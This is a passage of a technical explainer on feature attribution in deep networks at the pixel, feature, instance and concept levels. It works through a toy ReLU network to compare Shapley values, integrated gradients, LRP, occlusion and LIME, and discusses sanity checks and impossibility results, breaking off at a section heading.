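# Levels of feature attribution in deep networks: pixels, features, instances and concepts

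## What attribution is and what a level of attribution means

In machine learning, attribution divides credit for a model's output among units of some kind by giving each unit a number. When a neural network labels a photograph "zebra", an attribution might give large positive numbers to the pixels on the stripes and numbers near zero to those in the sky. Attribution is part of explainable AI, which tries to make trained models understandable to people. Developers use it to find out why a model fails. Users may want it too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where an attribution could show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

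An attribution method can assign credit for a prediction to pixels, regions of an image, parts inside the network, the examples the network learned from, or properties that a person can name, such as "striped". The choice of unit determines what the scores measure, so two attributions of the same prediction can look completely different without either being wrong.

### A network small enough to check by hand

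A deep network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The part of a layer that produces one activation is called a neuron, or a hidden unit if it sits between input and output. A classifier outputs one score per class, and an attribution normally explains one of these scores, such as the one for "zebra". The gradient of that score gives the rate at which it changes when each input changes by a tiny amount.

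A toy network with four pixels and two hidden units has all of these parts:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4), f = 2·h1 + h2

A pixel value of 0 is black and 1 is white. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the class score f is 2 + 1 = 3. For an all-black image, both hidden units and f equal 0. The attribution problem is how to divide the 3 among the pixels or the hidden units.

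The gradient at this image is (2, 2, 1, −1), so brightening x1 slightly would raise the score at twice the rate of brightening x3, and brightening x4 would lower it. These rates apply only to small changes around this image. They do not explain why the score is 3 rather than 0, and their sum is 4, not 3.

### Baselines and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of contributions (a₁, …, aₙ), one per input value, to a prediction f(x) relative to a reference input x′, called the baseline. They use a baseline because holding a cause responsible implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. They recommend an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, random draws from the training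 data and a blurred copy of the image.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions considerably. Sarpong and Commey work through the function f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each variable gets ½. Against (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit because only x2 differs from the baseline. In the toy network, x4 can never receive credit against an all-black baseline because it is itself black. A uniform grey baseline of (½, ½, ½, ½) also produces a score of 0, but x4 is now darker than its baseline value, which contributes to h2, and the attributions become 1, 1, ½, ½. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises the same problem for photographs, where the black pixels of a black car may matter greatly to the prediction and still get zero credit. It favours inpainting, which fills the removed region with plausible content, over any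 fixed colour.

Absence can also be defined statistically in different ways. One method replaces the missing inputs with draws from a reference distribution, regardless of the remaining inputs. Another draws only values that fit the remaining inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

Once a baseline is in place, it is possible to ask whether the books balance. Completeness is the property that the credits add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

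a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

For the toy image and a black baseline, the credits must sum to 3 − 0 = 3. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check, and consider it most desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. But completeness is a weak requirement, because even an absurd attribution that gives 3 to x1 and nothing to the other pixels satisfies it.

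### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for choosing one division comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the units are the players. For any set S of units, let v(S) be the output when the units in S keep their actual values and all the others sit at the baseline, minus the output at the baseline itself. With n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

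φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of units in S and the sum runs over every S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, meaning what it adds on joining S. The first is the chance that, if all the units join in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a unit's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the units could join.

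In the toy network with a black baseline, x1 adds 2 if x2 is already present and nothing otherwise. It comes after x2 in half of the orders, so its value is 1, and the same reasoning gives x2 a value of 1. Pixel x3 always adds 1 and x4 never adds anything, so the values of x1 to x4 are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

Sarpong and Commey set out the uniqueness theorem that justifies the rule. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions in every game: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable units get equal credit, a unit that never changes the outcome gets zero, and when one game is a weighted sum of others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. In the toy network, these conditions determine the credits. The payoff is 2 if x1 and x2 are both present, plus 1 if x3 is present. In the part worth 2, x3 and x4 make no difference, so they get zero, and x1 and x2 are interchangeable,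 so they get 1 each. The part worth 1 depends only on x3, which gets all of it. Adding the parts gives 1, 1, 1, 0, as before. The same argument works for any game, because every game is a weighted sum of games whose payoff is a fixed amount if all the units in some set are present and zero otherwise.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds no strong argument that these conditions are necessary, and observes that papers built on axioms tend to start from different ones and each conclude that their own method is the only possible one. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on the minimum of x1 and x2 at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, and it attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, the variable that sets the minimum. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each variable. Both answers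 are complete, and the researchers call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

A stronger objection to the Shapley value is that averaging can hide a large but rare loss. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) constructs a game with four useful players and two distractors. Each distractor adds 5 to most groups, but either one cancels a bonus of 60 that the four useful players earn together. The Shapley value gives each distractor +3, because the small gains are frequent and the large loss is rare. An alternative rule, the least core, minimizes the largest amount by which any group's credit falls short of its value. With either of two standard ways of breaking ties, it gives each distractor −10. Both sets of credits sum to 50, but the −10 is more useful to someone looking for a rare but serious failure.

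The other drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units. Even a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues report 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

### Levels

These definitions allow units other than pixels. Kera and colleagues write that "the choice of players and coalition values determines what an attribution explains", and researchers have used the Shapley value for both input features and training examples. A level of attribution is the class of units that an attribution uses. The four levels are pixel, feature, instance and concept.

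The units for a single image can be chosen in several ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists single pixels, square patches, superpixels (clusters of adjacent pixels with similar colour), the outlines of whole objects, and descriptive attributes such as "furry". Ideally, the units together cover the whole image. If the only units are objects, the road and the sky belong to no unit, so anything they contributed to the score can't be attributed.

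A hidden layer of an image network can also be divided in more than one way. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, a detector that the network runs at every position. Slicing the cube by position or by channel gives different sets of units from the same activations. Regions and internal units both belong to the feature level. In the literature, however, "feature attribution" usually means credit to any part of the input, including single pixels.

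Training examples qualify as units of attribution because a prediction depends on the whole training set, through the parameters, as well as on the input. It can therefore be traced back to either. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out a gap in each approach. Attribution to the input can identify a zebra's stripes without revealing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something unrelated. When a prediction is traced to training examples, the result can be one influential photograph, with no indication of which part of it mattered.

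At the concept level, the unit is a property that recurs across inputs. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 to 1 for the degree to which the property is present. They write concept attributions in the usual form, as a baseline value plus one contribution per concept, and measure the difference between that total and the model's output.

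Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" more narrowly, only for credit given to the input features of a single prediction, and treat examples and concepts as part of the broader category of explanation. The wider usage is better justified because the same mathematics applies to examples and concepts. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, also reserve the word for parts of the input, but the last step of their concept procedure scores how much each concept contributes to the output.

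### Level, technique and scope are separate choices

The level of attribution determines which units can receive credit, but not how to calculate that credit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) finds the same three techniques in use for input features, training data and internal components. Perturbation changes or removes a unit and measures how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as the unit changes. Linear approximation tries many combinations of present and absent units, fits a linear formula to the outputs and uses its coefficients as the credits. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) divides methods more finely, sorting those for input variables alone into seven families.

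The toy network makes the independence of the two choices visible. With a black baseline, the techniques give these credits:

| Technique | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Pixel total | h1 | h2 | Hidden-unit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit at a time | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear fit over all on/off combinations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

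The techniques assign different credits to pixels. Blacking out either x1 or x2 removes the whole contribution of h1, so removal counts those 2 points twice and the total comes to 5. All three techniques assign the same credits to hidden units, with the correct total, because f is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. Kůr and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for concepts. If the output is a linear function of the concept values plus a constant, then inserting concepts, removing them and multiplying gradients by values give identical credits, which account exactly for the prediction as rebuilt from those concepts.

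Poché and colleagues built a library that lets users set the unit of attribution to tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), words or sentences, whichever attribution method they use.

The kinds of attribution share the same form of calculation, and Zhang and colleagues hold that they differ "only in the choice of aspects", meaning units. But removing a unit is a different operation in each case. A pixel is removed by painting over it and running the network once more, while removing a training example means training the network again without it. Much of the research on training examples aims to avoid that extra computation.

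The remaining choice is scope: a local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one person's loan, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), the local attributions are 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. Their averages over all sixteen black-and-white images that four pixels can form are ½ and ¼, because each hidden unit is active in only four of those images. Both kinds of explanation can be given at more than one level. SAGE, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, computes global Shapley values for input features by using the model's average performance in place of its output. Poché and colleagues offer concept explanations both for a whole class and for a single text.

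### Four answers to one question

Each level of attribution credits the output of 3 to different things. At the pixel level, the Shapley value with a black baseline gives 1 each to x1, x2 and x3 and nothing to x4. At the feature level, h1 gets 2 and h2 gets 1. At the instance level, the credit goes to the training images that led to the network's weights, such as the weight of 2 on h1. At the concept level, it goes to properties that a person would recognise in many images. For example, "the first two pixels are both bright" might get 2 and "the third pixel is brighter than the fourth" might get 1.

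## Pixel level: credit to single input values

At the pixel level, each input value gets its own score, which is its share of the credit. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map or attribution map, with each score at its pixel's position. The main ways of computing the scores are plain gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods give different scores even on the four-pixel toy network.

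### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient sets

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

and needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. For the toy image (1, 1, 1, 0), the scores are (2, 2, 1, −1). Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it can vanish for an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as saturation, with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason why the output is 1 instead of 0.

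In deep networks the gradient also jumps about from one pixel to the next, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise added:

aᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ∂f(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ

where each gₖ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. Light noise makes no difference in the toy network, where the gradient is the same everywhere near the image. Guided backpropagation, another variant, sets negative gradients to zero wherever the backward pass goes through a ReLU. Its maps are crisp and attractive, and researchers have argued for years about whether they depend on what the network has learned.

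### Gradient times input and occlusion

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

or (2, 2, 1, 0) in the toy network. The black pixel x4 drops out. Occlusion uses no gradients. It blacks out one pixel at a time and records the loss:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

In the toy network, occlusion also gives (2, 2, 1, 0), which adds up to 5 although the output is only 3.

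The excess arises because x1 and x2 add their 2 points only together, and occlusion credits the full 2 to each. Gradient times input gives the same excess through a different calculation. Near this image, the network computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − x4 − 2. The method credits the four pixel terms, which sum to 5, and ignores the constant −2. That constant comes from the −1 inside h1, which is also why x1 and x2 act only together. In a ReLU network without such constants, called biases, the gradient times input values always sum to the output.

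Occlusion can also give too little credit. Suppose the score is the larger of x1 and x2, and both are 1. Removing either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both get zero credit, although together they produce the whole output. The Shapley value gives them ½ each. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often carry nearly the same information, so this error is likely to be common there.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the result of occlusion depends heavily on how much of the image is removed at once. When they slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, only the larger squares produced maps centred on the main subject. Occlusion is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every pixel. They mention reports of up to several hours for one image.

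### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids both saturation and the double counting in the toy network by looking at the whole way from the baseline x′ to the image x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from baseline to input, and the method averages each pixel's gradient along the way. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens. In the toy network, the image at step α is (α, α, α, 0). The unit h1 stays off until x1 + x2 exceeds 1, which happens at α = ½, so the gradients for x1 and x2 are 0 on the first half of the path and 2 on the second, an average of 1. The gradient for x3 is 1 throughout, and x4 doesn't change. The credits are therefore (1, 1, 1, 0), which add up to 3 and equal the Shapley values.

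Choosing a path other than the straight line can change how credit is divided. If x1 brightens first and x2 afterwards, h1 stays off during the first step and rises during the second, so x2 gets both points and x1 gets none. In the opposite order, x1 gets both. The Shapley value averages over such orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike.

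### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j hands its relevance rⱼ to the units i below it in proportion to what they contributed to its input. Let zᵢⱼ be the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and let bⱼ be the bias of j. The most basic version, ε-LRP, uses

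rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ + ε) ] · rⱼ

where ε is a tiny number, with the same sign as the rest of the denominator, that prevents division by zero. In the toy network, the output of 3 first splits into 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. The input to h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so x1 and x2 each receive 1/1 of its 2 points, while the bias absorbs −2. The pixels again get (2, 2, 1, 0). Ancona and colleagues show that this is no coincidence: in any network whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input.

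Another version of LRP, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and β respectively. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so x1 and x2 share the 2 points of h1 equally and the result is (1, 1, 1, 0).

DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. It replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the average slope between the two. When the toy image replaces a black one, the sum inside h1 goes from −1 to 1 and the output of h1 from 0 to 1, so the slope is ½. Multiplying this by the weight of 2 gives x1 and x2 one point each. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT takes much less computation than integrated gradients and approximates it well in most networks, but not in those that multiply activations together, where the credits may not add up to the change in the network's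 output.

The table shows how the methods divide the toy output of 3, with a black baseline where the method needs one.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total | Computation for n pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 | One pass each way |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | One pass each way |
| Single-pixel occlusion | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | n + 1 runs |
| ε-LRP | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | One pass each way |
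| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Two passes forward, one back |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2ⁿ runs if exact |

### Whether a single pixel means anything

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* questions whether pixels are the right unit. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, changes with simple adjustments such as brightness or contrast, and is far removed from a concept like "zebra". In the toy network, for example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give x1 a credit of 1, but switching x1 from black to white in a black-and-white image adds either 2 or 0 to the output, depending on x2. The credit of 1 is a fair split of a joint effect and never equals the effect of switching x1 alone.

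Pixel scores can still be useful when added together. For example, someone who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can add up the scores inside it. With integrated gradients, the scores for x1 and x2 sum to 2, which is exactly what the pair contributes, while with occlusion they sum to 4.

### What "absent" means for a pixel

No pixel value stands for "missing", and a network may treat even black as evidence. In the toy network, x4 gets no credit with a black baseline, ½ with a grey one and all the credit with a white one. The first three pixels of the image are white, so only x4 differs from the white baseline, and the credits are (0, 0, 0, 1). These are complete because they sum to 1, the difference between the toy image's score of 3 and the white image's score of 2. But they explain why the image scores higher than a white one, which may not be the question of interest.

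Sundararajan and colleagues would reject the white baseline because its score isn't near zero, but their rule allows both black and grey, which score 0. Sarpong and Commey list another option, averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data. In the toy network, averaging the attributions over black, grey and white gives (⅔, ⅔, ½, ½). The result no longer depends on a single colour, but each attribution now mixes three comparisons and is harder to put into words.

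Replacing pixels can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may then drop merely because the network has never seen such an image. The same problem affects a common test of attribution methods, which deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural images, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method, so they relied on axioms.

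### Sanity checks with random networks

An edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model, can pick out the bird in a photograph much as a convincing heatmap does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They randomised one network, the ImageNet photo classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps. In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

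One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which works with regions, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change even when all the weights were random. For an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, its maps for a trained and a random network were almost identical. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, and the correlation remained high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when they included the signs.

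The toy network shows how this can happen. If randomizing the output weights changes them from 2 and 1 to −1 and 3, gradient times input changes from (2, 2, 1, 0) to (−1, −1, 3, 0). The first three scores change, but the black pixel's score stays at zero. In an image with a large black background, the object stands out whatever the weights are, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

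Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this point about an earlier workshop version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They observed that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, every network gives these pixels a score of zero, and the shared zeros raise the correlation. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which is what they got from multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it dropped to 0. They claimed only that this test had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. They also conceded that a display that drops the signs can mislead even if the scores are sound, because people look at the picture and not the numbers.

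The verdict on guided backpropagation is less certain than it seemed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted the test. If an image contains nothing but one digit, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit. So they built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so the method does respond to training on at least some tasks. Deng and colleagues, however, cite a proof that guided backpropagation essentially recovers the input image. According to Adebayo and colleagues, that proof holds under certain conditions, particularly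 for networks with random weights, so the two findings can both be right.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and questioned whether the amount a map changes under randomisation measures its quality. Pure noise gets a nearly perfect score because two noise maps never resemble each other, so noisy methods such as the plain gradient have an advantage. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure, since the randomised upper layers still receive their input from trained lower ones. If a lower layer doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above it can. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By the paper's formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights give the weaker group the greater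 positive effect at most about 3% of the time.

Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation check with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that deletion tests also have a weakness, because the altered images are unnatural, so this result doesn't settle which methods are best. They advise using randomisation only as a pass/fail test, which seems right because a map that never changes can't explain what a network learned, but one that changes more isn't necessarily better.

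### The disagreement problem

People often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores. They said two methods disagreed if the top features were different, were in a different order or had opposite signs.

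Krishna and colleagues measured such conflicts for six methods on four datasets. On ImageNet photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods did similarly badly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole superpixels, had a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may matter a great deal. However, LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods. Both switch parts of the image on and off and fit a linear formula to the results, so they might agree well on any units.

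Methods conflict partly because they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues distinguish between the effect of a tiny change and the contribution relative to a baseline. In their example, two investments are worth 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. With 1,000 in the first and 50 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 500. The gradient ranks the second higher, which is also correct, because an extra unit of money would earn more there. Krishna and colleagues' results for a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features fit this distinction well. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

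That explanation is only partial, because on photographs the methods also disagreed within these pairs. It also helps only users who know which quantity they need. In 86% of the responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, people either settled conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more, with a setting to adjust how much they disagree. This might make a network easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so more agreement is not in itself evidence of faithfulness.

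### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about the network's behaviour near the input, such as whether the score rises, or changes at all, if a pixel gets slightly brighter. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

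The theorem takes any two candidate behaviours of the network within a distance δ of a pixel's current value, such as "rising" and "falling". The user chooses between them by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each for the worst-case network in the class. Then

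specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin works just as well as using the attribution. This holds under two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood, and the class of networks must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

An example with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is black, with value 0. Between 0.7 and 0.9, network A equals x − 0.3, so its score rises with brightness, while network B equals 1.3 − x, so its score falls. Both networks give 0.5 at the input, and both can run in a straight line from that interval down to 0 at the baseline. Completeness then forces the same attribution, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, for both networks, so the attribution can't be used to tell them apart. Linearity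 extends the example to images with many pixels, because the other pixels may have no effect.

The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee that a positive score means that increasing the input value raises the output, or that a zero score means that the output doesn't depend on it. Such conclusions are still correct for a linear model, and the theorem doesn't exclude methods that rely on further assumptions about the data or the training. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both, so the theorem is not proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, as Sarpong and Commey describe it. However, these properties don't help answer questions about local behaviour.

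Worst cases might be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and checked 20 examples on each, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method noticeably beat chance on images, even though gradients are designed for local questions.

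Integrated gradients was arguably never meant to predict the effect of small changes. It divides up the difference in output between the input and a baseline, and in the example above, 0.5 is the correct amount for both networks. This seems to justify the definition, but not how people use the method. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. For questions like that, they recommend changing the input and running the model again. This works but can require many runs. They estimate that checking whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, if the network's output can't change too steeply.

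*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The basic proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. It takes four lines and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. The result applies beyond images, but neighbouring pixels are an obvious case of correlated features.

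### Vision transformers and the state of the field in 2026

Most of these methods date from the years when convolutional networks dominated image recognition. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the common model ViT-B/16, and repeatedly mix information between them. A mechanism called attention calculates from the image how much each patch takes from every other patch. Gradients still work as before, but in LRP, relevance no longer adds up from layer to layer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that this happens because the attention weights depend on the input, and so does layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations by their own mean and spread. One remedy is to treat the attention weights and the rescaling as fixed and send relevance only through the content that the patches exchange. Another method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance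 through the calculation of the attention weights.

The same study introduces a new method, the Routing Game, which describes the backward pass as a game in which two players decide where credit flows. At its standard setting it reproduces αβ-LRP exactly for ReLU networks. The researchers compared it with older methods on ViT-B/16, using 565 ImageNet photographs with precise outlines of the objects. They measured how much of the attribution fell inside the outline and, separately, how the network's output held up as they deleted the top-scoring 20% of pixels. A lower output after deletion suggests a more faithful map. These are some of the results, with each method tuned to place credit on the object:

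| Method | Credit inside the object (higher is better) | Output during deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP (80 superpixels) | 0.565 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The Routing Game places the most credit on the object, but AttnLRP does best on deletion, and SmoothGrad also beats the Routing Game there. The Routing Game reached only 6.78 on deletion even when its developers tuned it for that measure. Credit on the object and deletion measure different things, since a network may use the water around a boat to recognise it, and a faithful map should then highlight the water. One setting of the Routing Game controls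 how widely the credit spreads. Over part of its range, the share inside the object falls from 0.72 to 0.46 for the same network and photographs, so a neat map may reflect the setting as much as the network.

The researchers also revisited the sanity checks. On ViT-B/16 with fully random weights, the standard version of the Routing Game still produced maps that had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original maps, ignoring signs. Yet the routes by which credit travelled backwards through the original and randomized networks differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. So at least part of the failure arises in the last step, which reduces a calculation over many routes to one number per pixel. Such failures now have wider consequences because researchers also use attributions to correct faults in image models and to steer the output of language models.

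Another approach changes the network instead of the attribution method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a vision transformer designed to make its predictions explainable patch by patch. Randomising its weights changed its maps considerably. However, HiT assigns credit to patches instead of single pixels, and it can't explain a network that is already trained.

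## Feature level: credit to regions, variables and internal units

In attribution research, "feature" can mean either a meaningful part of the input, such as an image region, a word in a text or a column in a table, or a unit inside the network, such as a neuron or a channel. Credit to a region shows where in an image the evidence lay, while credit to a channel shows which part of the network responded to it.

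### LIME and superpixels

The best-known method for regions is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs only the outputs of a model, so it works with any classifier. For an image, it has four steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into n superpixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the image by greying out random sets of superpixels. For each copy z, a list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are still visible.
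3. The network scores every copy.
4. LIME fits a linear formula g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ to the scores, and each coefficient wᵢ is the credit of one superpixel.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives less weight to copies at a greater distance D from the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that drives the less useful coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula with those alone. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for a photograph. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took them about ten minutes.

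"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of explaining an image classifier with a linear formula over superpixels. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image, no linear formula will fit it. The presence or absence of superpixels also can't express behaviour that doesn't depend on any region, such as a model labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro" because of the colour of the whole image.

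The result also depends on the segmentation. LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups pixels by local similarity. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) investigates whether other algorithms lead to different explanations. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes the automatic division as unacceptable when something partly covers an object or the image is noisy, because the algorithm ignores what the image shows. Its tool lets people draw the regions by hand, although such regions reflect what the user already expects to matter. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for images of documents, which look very different from the photographs that superpixel algorithms usually handle.

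### Groups that match the network

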